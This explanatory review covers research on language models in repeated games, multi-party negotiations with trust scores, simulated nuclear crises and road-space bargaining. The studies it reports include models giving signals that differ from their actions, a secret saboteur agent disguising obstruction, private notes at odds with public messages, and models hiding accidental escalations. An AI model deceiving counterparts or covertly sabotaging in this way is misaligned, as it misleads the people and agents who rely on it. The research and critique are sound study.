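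## Repeated games and repeated negotiations

The house buyers and chip traders in the last section had no later deal to think about. When the same parties expect to meet again and know what happened before, each can reward cooperation and punish betrayal. A concession that seems to gain nothing now may then lead to a better deal next time.

### Tit-for-tat and grim trigger

Economists often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without talking. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) gave both players 8 points if they both cooperated and 5 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got nothing. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does (10 instead of 8, or 5 instead of 0), but both players earn less if they both defect than if they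 both cooperate.

In a repeated game, players can respond to each other's earlier choices. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last choice. A grim-trigger player cooperates until the partner defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game. Suppose each meets a partner who defects in round 2 and cooperates in every other round. The table shows each player's choices (C for cooperate, D for defect) and points.

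| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's choice | C | D | C | C | C | C | – | – |
| Tit-for-tat | C, 8 | C, 0 | D, 10 | C, 8 | C, 8 | C, 8 | 42 | 42 |
| Grim trigger | C, 8 | C, 0 | D, 10 | D, 10 | D, 10 | D, 10 | 48 | 18 |

The grim-trigger player, who never forgives, earns six points more here, but only because the partner keeps cooperating while being exploited. If the partner instead plays tit-for-tat apart from the one slip, the grim-trigger player's total falls to 33. A tit-for-tat player facing the same partner gets 28, because the two then take turns punishing each other. A player who ignored the slip would get 40.

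Cooperation also depends on whether the players know when the game will end. If both know which round is the last, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't secure cooperation in the last one, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. If another round always follows with probability δ, cooperating with a grim-trigger player earns an average total of 8 ÷ (1 − δ). Defecting earns 10 now and 5 in each later round, for an average total of 10 + 5δ ÷ (1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 0.4 or more.

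### GPT-4 in ten-round games

Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other models from 2022 and 2023 play 144 kinds of two-player game in which each player had two options. Every game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the earlier results. GPT-4 scored best overall. But when a partner defected in the first round and then always cooperated, GPT-4 never cooperated again.

Relabelling the options, changing points to dollars and adding cover stories made little difference. When the prompt explained that the partner would defect only once, GPT-4 defected from the start. That earns the most points against such a partner, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 misunderstood the game. GPT-4 doesn't seem to have reasoned about the end of the game, since it played the last round like the others and didn't change its play when the chance of another round changed. But it started cooperating again when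 the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes. People also forgive more readily when they know that mistakes are possible.

GPT-4 had more trouble with a game called the Battle of the Sexes. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose different events, both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns, which gives each player 85 points over ten rounds. With a partner who alternated, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every round, so it got 50 points and the partner got 35.

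When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next choice, it correctly predicted the pattern from round 5 onwards, but it still didn't take turns. It started taking turns when the prompt had it predict the partner's choice and then reason about its own.

In a test of this prompt, 195 people played both games against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. They knew that they might face a person or a machine. In the Battle of the Sexes, the step increased coordination and participants' scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation but not participants' scores. Participants also guessed more often that they were playing a person when GPT-4 used the prediction step. Nobody played against a person, so the experiment can't show how GPT-4 compares with a human partner.

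Other models of the period were more forgiving. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round games run by Fontana and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 cooperated at least as much as a typical person.

### What newer models do

Several studies from 2026 cover models such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which are newer than GPT-4 but no longer the latest. The largest, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, depending on their partner's last choice.

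| | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso compares Claude to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger because Claude cooperated slightly more often right after a defection, but both strategies defect at that point. They differ once the partner has gone back to cooperating. In the six-round example, the partner cooperates four times before the last round. The tit-for-tat player cooperates after all four, and the grim-trigger player after only one. Gemini's lower rates after cooperation are therefore better evidence for the comparison to grim trigger. At least for Gemini 3 Pro, though, some of the gap comes from always defecting in the last round,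 which alone would reduce an otherwise perfect cooperator's rate from nine out of nine to eight out of nine.

Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar games. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last of 20 rounds if its partner had been generous, while GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated with generous partners who had a good reputation, which doesn't fit Affonso's finding that Gemini 3 Pro always defects at the end.

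The new models in this second study responded strongly to how they were treated, cooperating 91 per cent of the time with a generous partner and 18 per cent with one programmed to exploit them. But in disputes over the jersey, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini competed almost as often after a friendly message as after a hostile one. A defection is easier to recognise than a hostile turn that also contains an offer, which may explain some of the difference.

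Repetition also matters more to these models than a general willingness to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed six models to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 0 for universal defection to 100 for full cooperation, average payoffs were 7 when the models played once and 59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner. When they had a new partner each round and could see that partner's record, payoffs were only 23 to 32. Varying the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference to play with the same partner. This may reflect sound reasoning, because cooperation can be rational in their prisoner's dilemma whenever the chance is at least 0.5.

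Small changes to the setup can matter as much as the choice of model. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8 per cent of the time in Affonso's games but between 43 and 57 per cent in de Melo and colleagues' games, which had different payoffs, partners and prompts. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 per cent of the time with a plainly worded persona and 23 per cent with a more descriptive version of the same persona. Against four simple programs, the same change in wording shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 points on average. Playing against a copy therefore increased the effect of the wording for GPT-5.2, but it reduced the effect for a DeepSeek model.

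### Predicting people with base and aligned models

A model that plays differently from people might still predict their behaviour well. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with aligned versions of the same models, which have been trained further, usually to give responses that human raters approve of.

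The researchers tested 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 decisions by people whose opponents were language models. For each decision, they gave the model the rules and the history so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible answer. If a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.2, it predicted a 75 per cent chance of acceptance (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2)). The better model in each pair was the one whose predictions correlated more strongly with what people did.

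| Game | The person's decision | Decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Accept or reject a division of money | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Buy or refuse a product after the seller's message | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Accept a price, reject it or deal with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | Choose one of two options | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
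| Total | | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

Base models won nearly ten times as often. The matrix games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, with data from Akata and colleagues' 195 participants. Shapira and colleagues excluded about half of the possible comparisons because a model gave too little probability to the valid answers or both models predicted badly. Base models still won under stricter and looser exclusion rules, and when both versions had identical prompts.

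Among models with at least 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the base models' median advantage in correlation was 0.43 in negotiation and 0.36 in bargaining, but only 0.11 in the matrix games. Base models had the higher correlation in 81 of the 94 matrix-game comparisons, though usually by a small margin.

The result reversed when there was no history. The table gives the number of wins for base and aligned models, in that order.

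| | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Negotiation | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Persuasion | 23–30 | 31–8 |

In the first round, only the aligned models' lead in bargaining is too large to attribute to chance. But aligned models also won 57 to 14 on matrix games that people played only once, and 62 to 28 on choices between two lotteries. In those matrix games, aligned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard solution, and so were people's choices.

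Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment makes models predict how people ought to behave. In theory, a common form of alignment training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's approval score, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β lets the model move further from the base version. Suppose a base model gives a 70 per cent chance that someone will reject an insulting offer and a 30 per cent chance that they will accept it. If raters prefer acceptance by one point and β is 0.5, the odds of acceptance increase about 7.4 times, and its probability rises to 76 per cent. The aligned model would then predict that people will accept the offer, when most would retaliate by rejecting it.

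This explanation is plausible but unproven. Raters usually judge a model's own replies rather than its forecasts about other people, and the study doesn't show that aligned models' errors are concentrated where people retaliated. The history also includes the person's earlier decisions, and base models may be better at continuing a pattern in them, such as predicting a fourth refusal from someone who has refused three offers. That would also explain why their advantage appears only after the first round. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether aligned models do especially badly when a person who has been accepting offers suddenly rejects an unfair one.

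*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which used a much larger collection of psychology experiments, also found that base models predicted people's responses better than post-trained models did. This held across model families, sizes and types of post-training. The collection includes risky choices as well as repeated games, so the exceptions that Shapira and colleagues found may be fairly narrow.

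A model could predict that people would punish a bad offer and still accept every bad offer it received, just as GPT-4 correctly predicted its partner's turn-taking without taking turns itself. Claude Opus 4.6, an aligned model, defected more than 95 per cent of the time after its partner did, so the results do not show that alignment prevents models from retaliating. The finding matters most to researchers who use models as stand-ins for people.

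### Trust over twenty negotiations

Most evidence about repeated play comes from games in which players choose between set options and can't converse freely. This is true of the studies by Akata, Affonso, de Melo, Tewolde, Ye and their colleagues, and of 39 per cent of the decisions in the study of base and aligned models. The other 61 per cent come from games with written messages, but the models predicted only people's decisions, not their messages. None of these studies labelled threats or appeals to rules, so they can't provide an escalation ratio. How often a model cooperates in games with set options also may not predict how often it does so in conversation. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely cooperated in Affonso's games, but most of its moves in the jersey dispute counted as cooperative.

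*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026) came closer to repeated negotiation in words. Five parties negotiated 20 times, each time about a new project. They had to settle five issues, such as budget and location, with four options each. They took turns proposing a complete deal, and the others voted on it and explained their votes publicly. A deal needed four of the five votes, including the proposer's, and a negotiation ended without agreement after 15 failed proposals.

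Each party had private priorities and a minimum score it was supposed to get from any deal. One party secretly tried to make every negotiation fail and disguised its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. In every episode, at least seven of the 1,024 possible deals met the minimums of all four honest parties.

The agents couldn't see transcripts of earlier episodes. Their only memory was a private trust score for each other party, from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. The researchers tried three ways of updating it:

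- With the beta reputation system, the model counted good and bad behaviour and a formula set trust to (G + 1) ÷ (G + B + 2). G and B are running totals of scaled counts, with older evidence counting for less.
- With a rubric, the model scored each party on five measures, such as how often its vote had sunk a deal.
- With free-form assessment, the model chose its own criteria.

Under the rubric and free-form methods, the new trust score was 70 per cent of the old one plus 30 per cent of the latest assessment. A party that started at 0.5 and got an assessment of 0.1 would drop to 0.38.

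The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Sarker and colleagues counted the saboteur as detected when an honest agent trusted it less than any other party. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. In the main setting, agents detected the saboteur in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments by the fifth episode. No method was best for both models, but the beta reputation system was the most consistent.

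Agreement improved much less reliably. The table shows the share of episodes with free-form trust that ended in a deal. In one setting, the prompts made two of the honest parties hard bargainers, which hold out for more than their minimum. In the other, only one honest party was a hard bargainer, and the parties' private priorities also differed from those in the first setting.

| | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one |
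|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0% | 36.5% | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Trust scores | 47.0% | 48.5% | 46.5% | 45.0% |
| Trust scores and advice on using them | 47.0% | 52.5% | 53.5% | 68.5% |
| Advice, but every score fixed at 0.5 | 41.5% | 31.0% | 36.5% | 49.0% |

Trust scores alone never raised agreement significantly, whichever method produced them. With both scores and advice, Grok's agreement rate was 12 points higher than with no trust scores in one setting and 23 points higher in the other. Advice with uninformative scores didn't have this effect, so the scores must have helped.

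The researchers took scores that Grok had formed without advice and gave them to Grok agents that had advice. With one hard bargainer and the beta reputation system, agreement still rose from 35.5 to 66 per cent, so better scores weren't the main reason for Grok's improvement. The researchers call the potential that Grok left unused without advice the trust-agreement gap. Cosentino and colleagues similarly found that models could learn what the other side wanted without getting better deals.

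The voting rule helps explain the gap. If the saboteur votes no, a deal proposed by an honest party needs yes votes from all three other honest parties. If each independently voted yes half the time, one such deal in eight would pass. In the setting with two hard bargainers, about 90 per cent of Gemini's failed episodes with trust scores included a deal that met every honest party's minimum but failed because one hard bargainer voted no along with the saboteur. That hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but almost never noted in its private reasoning that its own vote was therefore decisive. Some agents reasoned that the deal would fail anyway.

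This is partly because the hard bargainers were instructed to concede only once the other parties seemed unlikely to offer more. The gap may also be specific to certain models. Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini and Grok partly because these models had room to improve. Without any trust scores, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5 per cent of episodes and hardly ever accepted less than its minimum. No people took part, so it is unknown whether human negotiators would have made better use of the same scores.

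## Escalation between models in simulated nuclear crises and a contest over road space

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested language models in simulated crises where refusing to give way can end in nuclear war. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself.

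### The rules of the crises

The two fictional countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more warheads and a cautious president who worries about looking weak, while Beta has a bigger army and an unpredictable premier. Each game began with one of seven scenarios, such as a race for rare minerals, a test of an alliance or fear of a first strike.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next action. It then declared what it intended to do (its signal) and chose what it would actually do (its action), which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time. The prompt listed the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns. If the opponent had taken a nuclear action far beyond its signal, a record of this stayed in the prompt for longer and gradually faded.

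The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Each action had a score, but the models saw only the descriptions. Here are ten of them.

| Score | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender completely |
| −38 | Withdraw from forward outposts |
| −15 | Cease military activities and propose a ceasefire |
| −5 | Make symbolic gestures of restraint |
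| 0 | Return all forces to their pre-crisis positions |
| 80 | Launch a full-scale conventional assault |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" |
| 450 | Hit a military target with a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres with nuclear weapons |

The side with the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A lead of five points won the game at once. Otherwise, the side with more territory won when time ran out. Nine games had no deadline in the story and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

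Payne also added accidents to imitate the confusion of war. Any action scoring 125 or more had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being replaced by an action up to three rungs higher, and only the side responsible knew that the escalation was unintended.

Payne treats gaps between signals and actions as deception, but it isn't clear that a false signal could fool anyone when it mattered. According to the paper's appendix, the opponent saw a signal only on the next turn, together with the action it was supposed to disguise. A false signal could then affect a country's reputation, but it couldn't hide the attack that came with it. (Elsewhere the appendix describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, which doesn't fit this.)

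### How far each model escalated

Claude's highest action in a game had a median score of about 850, with or without a deadline. GPT-5.2's median was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Gemini's highest action varied much more from game to game. The table gives some of Payne's other results, and its rows for wins exclude games between copies of the same model.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
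|---|---|---|---|
| Average action, no deadline | 187 | 183 | 78 |
| Average action, deadline | 198 | 180 | 200 |
| Wins, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins, deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Games in which the model reached 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |

Claude usually did what it had signalled when its actions were mild, but most of its nuclear actions went further than it had signalled. Some of this gap was due to accidents, which are included in the recorded actions. Gemini was the least predictable, and in some of its reasoning it described this as a deliberate tactic. GPT-5.2 mostly signalled and showed restraint until a deadline approached. When it played a copy of itself without a deadline, the game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

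Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game about a feared first strike. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but accidents twice raised its actions to 1,000, from 725 and 950. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the design because accidents could only make actions more aggressive and Payne included them in the models' totals. The median of 900 comes from the highest actions listed for GPT-5.2's eight deadline games. Undoing the two accidents lowers it to about 790, so the accidents don't account for the rise from 175.

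The result that attracted the most attention was tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. Payne counted any action scoring 450 or more as such use, including two rungs that only threaten a strategic strike. He notes that models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with actual use may be lower. The 95 per cent is also a share of games rather than turns, and according to the forum post, even the most aggressive model chose actions at this level no more than 11 per cent of the time.

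Payne also reports that nuclear threats rarely worked. After an action scoring 125 or more, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn only 25 per cent of the time. But he doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after conventional actions, so it's unclear whether nuclear threats made de-escalation more or less likely.

### Easing pressure and conceding

Eight of the 30 actions had negative scores, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) writes that models would reduce violence but never give ground.

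A country that uses a tactical nuclear weapon on one turn and only conventional artillery on the next has greatly eased the pressure but conceded nothing. Withdrawing from an outpost it could have kept would be a concession. Likewise, a seller who stops threatening to report a buyer has eased the pressure, and if the seller then offers a refund, that is a concession. The de-escalation ratio used for consumer disputes counts both easing pressure and conceding.

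Payne's scale doesn't separate them perfectly either. Proposing a ceasefire is one of the eight accommodating actions, although a country can propose one without giving up any land. Returning to pre-crisis positions is scored as a neutral zero, but it would be a large concession for a country that had captured territory. Payne doesn't report how often the models that chose this action were ahead.

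The models also never told the other side about their accidents, which occurred in 46 turns, even though the prompt suggested doing so. Some reasoned that looking reckless might be useful.

### Could backing down ever pay?

If the opponent launches a full-scale conventional assault, which scores 80, a country that does the same leaves no gap between the scores. Returning its forces to their original positions leaves a gap of 80, and proposing a ceasefire leaves a gap of 95, so the country loses more territory if it proposes a ceasefire.

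Milder actions reduced the damage to both sides' forces, and actions below 125 couldn't cause accidents. But returning to the original positions had almost the same advantages as proposing a ceasefire and lost less territory. The opponent might have eased off in response to a conciliatory gesture, but a ceasefire couldn't end the game. Games ended with a decisive lead, a surrender, mutual nuclear war or the turn limit, and one side's gain was always the other's loss.

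The models didn't know the scores, but they could see the territorial balance each turn and learn from it. The stories also gave them reasons not to back down. In the alliance story, for example, looking weak would make regional partners defect to the rival. Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to capitulate, or that they expected any concession to ruin their reputations. It is at least as likely that they saw no advantage in conceding.

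GPT-5.2's behaviour without deadlines complicates this explanation. Under the same rules, it escalated too little to win and lost all four games against other models. A model already willing to lose territory slowly would have given up very little more by making a symbolic gesture at −5 instead of returning to its original positions at 0. GPT-5.2 never did so, which is some evidence for Payne's view, though hardly proof. A better test would let both sides accept a ceasefire and keep something they valued. If models still never proposed one, the scoring would be a much weaker explanation.

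### What the deadlines changed

The effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, success requires "decisive nuclear action". In another, an enemy is planning to overthrow the government and "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents. Without deadlines, three of its four games against other models were against Claude, while five of its eight games with deadlines were against Gemini.

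Still, against Claude, GPT-5.2 lost all three games without deadlines and won all three with deadlines. Claude's and Gemini's average actions barely changed, so the stories with deadlines didn't make every model more aggressive. The mineral race is a useful case because its story threatens economic decline rather than national destruction. Whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

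A known last turn also removes the threat of retaliation. In the repeated games that de Melo and colleagues studied, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last of 20 rounds. A known ending may therefore affect this model's behavior in quite different settings, although two studies with different rules can't establish that.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's training on human feedback created a strong preference for restraint that an imminent defeat could overcome. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. Comparing the same scenario with and without a deadline would at least show whether the deadline caused the escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests other factors this way. It adds sentences about threats to national survival and the weapons available, and compares the results with those from the original scenario.

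### The missing human comparison

No people played Payne's game. He contrasts the models' behaviour with the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945, but real leaders know that people would die, and wargame players don't face that. League and Dawson (2026) also note in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that wargames bias players towards action. A matched human baseline would need people to play the same scenarios under the same rules.

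*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, which compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other simulations in which models tended to use nuclear weapons first when they faced defeat in a conventional war, not when their state was about to collapse. Its author had reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises. GPT-5.2's late escalation may therefore be less peculiar to models than it looks.

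In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between models provide data on models, not on how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suspect that the models escalate because writing on nuclear strategy discusses threats and resolve far more than how to end a war or tolerate defeat. They also say Payne suggests that training on human feedback makes models escalate, but his hypothesis about GPT-5.2 is nearly the reverse.

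League and Dawson suggest that the objectives in the game may cause the escalation. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, Red had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed.

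League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell whether the objectives or the free-form moves explain the difference from Payne's results. They propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying both features.

Payne doesn't seem to have published a reply to these critics, but in his paper he responds to a related objection, that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave in certain ways. He argues that some historical context is useful, that each model played both countries, and that the models behaved very differently in the same setting. These differences are a good reason to think that the setting didn't determine everything. They don't resolve the objection about objectives, because a game that rewards escalation could make every model more aggressive and still leave differences between them.

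### Nuclear crises and consumer disputes

In the jersey disputes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded competitively to only about a tenth of non-competitive turns and essentially never walked away. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 often threatened to destroy cities. Neither experiment is better evidence of what Claude is like, because a model may behave differently in different situations, just as a person can be accommodating about a refund and ruthless at poker.

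The experiments used different versions of Claude and gave them opposing instructions. The prompt for the jersey dispute called for compromise, and both sides could gain from a trade. In the nuclear crises, one side had to lose, and the more aggressive action gained territory. The measures also differ, since Claude's median of 850 is based on only the most extreme turn of each game (its average action was below 200), while an escalation ratio does not measure severity.

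### Bidding for road space

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* describes an experiment that varied the agents' objectives directly. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, divided up a road. One represented self-driving cars and the other cars with human drivers, but no people took part.

In each round, both agents first wrote a private bid for the share of the road they wanted, with a note explaining it. They then wrote a public bid and a message to the other side. They reached agreement if the public bids added up to 1 or less. If they had not agreed after five rounds, the road was split in proportion to the number of vehicles on each side. Every extra round reduced the value of the outcome by 10 per cent.

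The researchers instructed each agent either to get as much of the road as possible or to find a fair division. They also varied the traffic and whether the agents received information about road safety. Of the 1,080 negotiations, 750 ended in agreement. The agents' objectives had a large effect on the results.

| Objectives | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31% |
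| Only the human-driven side fair | 63% |
| Only the self-driving side fair | 85% |
| Both fair | Nearly 100% |

(These figures combine negotiations with and without the safety information.)

The researchers found conflict escalation (answering pressure or a dismissal with a higher bid) at least once in all 330 negotiations that failed, but in only 2.7 per cent of those that succeeded. Part of this difference follows from the rules. Suppose the self-driving side bids 0.60 and the human-driven side bids 0.45.

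| | Self-driving bid | Human-driven bid | Total | Reduction still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Round 2, if the human-driven side lowers its bid | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | None |
| Round 2, if it raises its bid instead | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Round 3, if the self-driving side then concedes 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

The higher bid doubles the reduction needed for agreement, so even after the self-driving side concedes, the two are only back where they started. In one real negotiation, the self-driving side lowered its bid from 0.85 to 0.65 over five rounds while the human-driven side raised its own from 0.30 to 0.50, and the bids totaled 1.15 in every round. After they failed to agree, the self-driving side received about 0.78 of the road, more than its final bid.

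Most successful negotiations also ended too soon for anyone to escalate. The 330 failures lasted ten turns each, or 3,300 of the experiment's 4,958 turns. That leaves 1,658 turns for the 750 agreements, an average of about 2.2 each. A round is two turns, so at most 79 agreements can have taken more than one round, and nobody can raise a bid in the first. Escalation occurred in 20 agreements, which is at least 25 per cent of those where it was possible. That is still far below 100 per cent, but the gap is much smaller than the original comparison suggests.

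The agents' objectives probably also contributed to the association between higher bids and failure to agree, since an instruction to take as much road as possible could cause both. Negotiations between two aggressive agents made up a quarter of the experiment but accounted for 187 of the 330 failures.

The researchers also counted "constructive reciprocity", when one agent gave reasons or acknowledged the other's point and the other replied with an acknowledgement. This occurred in 49.5 per cent of agreements and 19.7 per cent of failed negotiations. Length can't explain the difference, because most agreements had only one opportunity for such an exchange and the failed negotiations had nine. The agents' objectives could still explain it, since agents seeking a fair division would presumably acknowledge each other more often.

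### Private and public attitudes

Each private note and public message received one of six labels: acknowledge, evidence, ignore, dismiss, push or threat. The private and public labels matched in only 44.5 per cent of turns. When the agent privately dismissed the opponent's position, for example, it publicly pushed for a concession 40 per cent of the time. It usually kept the same bid in these cases and changed only how it presented its demand.

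The mismatches do not establish that the agents lied. Gemma wrote and labelled both the public messages and the private notes, and the paper reports no comparison with human labels. The labelling instructions also differed. A private note counted as a push only if it explicitly stated an intention to change the opponent's position, so a message and a note could get different labels even if the agent's attitude was the same. The notes also may not reveal what caused the agent's bid, since the model generated them in the same response as the public message.

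The bids can also converge while the private notes remain hostile. In one successful negotiation between two fair-minded agents, the self-driving side wrote in its last note that it doubted its opponent really wanted a balanced agreement, and the human-driven side wrote in its note that the other's position was unreasonable. Their final public bids were 0.65 and 0.35.

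## Changing a model's negotiating style by prompt or training

When two copies of Gemma negotiated over road space, how often they agreed depended heavily on the objectives in their prompts, so no single agreement rate describes the model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) shows in a much larger experiment how far prompts can change one model's negotiating behavior. People competed by writing prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o mini.

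### A competition between prompts

The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries and ranged from beginners to experienced negotiators. They practised with the sale of a used lamp. In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. After seeing how their agents had done, 197 participants entered prompts for the final, which covered the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each contract had several issues, so the agents could concede on one issue to gain on another. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

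The agents competed on the value they claimed for themselves, the value the two sides created together, the impression they left on the other side, and speed. They earned nothing from a failed price negotiation and 500 of a possible 3,500 points from a failed contract negotiation.

In the table negotiation, one agent reached a deal 9 per cent of the time and another 96 per cent. In the final, the rates ranged from about 40 to 87 per cent. Every agent faced the same opponents, so these differences come from the prompts. In Kwon and colleagues' 2025 study, four models with similar instructions reached agreement in 47 to 100 per cent of jersey disputes. The tasks aren't comparable, but agreement rates varied at least as much across one model's prompts as across those four models.

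Before each participant's advice, however, the researchers told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the advice. In pilot tests, this made the model follow the advice more closely. The range therefore shows how much GPT-4o mini's behaviour can change when someone tries to suppress its habits, and ordinary prompts would probably change it less.

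### Warmth and dominance

GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding the other side's needs) and for dominance (being firm and pressing one's own needs). The scores describe the instructions rather than what the agents wrote. The scales are separate, so a prompt can score high on both. As a check, one of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts, and the agreement between those ratings and GPT-4.5's was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect.

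Vaccaro and colleagues then used regressions to relate the two scores to the results. The table shows how much an agent's own result changed with 50 extra points of warmth or dominance. Figures in brackets could easily be due to chance.

| | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | (−$1) | (+$0.50) |
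| Chair | +$3 | (−$1) | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points | (+26 points) | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | (−17 points) | (+10 points) |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though on slightly worse terms. A completed rental deal was worth roughly 2,700 points to each side on average, compared with 500 for an impasse, so a few extra deals easily made up for the difference in terms. That difference may also overstate how much warmth worsened the terms. If a warm agent closes a deal with a tough opponent where other agents would have reached an impasse, that deal lowers its average per completed deal, even if warmth didn't worsen the terms of its other deals.

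Warm agents and their counterparts also created more value together, but this difference too disappeared among completed deals, so warmth doesn't seem to have helped them find better trades. Warmth improved the impression agents left mainly by helping them reach a deal. In the chair negotiation, 50 more points of warmth raised the other side's rating by about 0.25, but by only 0.01 when the two had agreed. The agents themselves gave these ratings. In a separate check, an AI's ratings of 228 negotiation experiences correlated at 0.58 with those of the people who had taken part.

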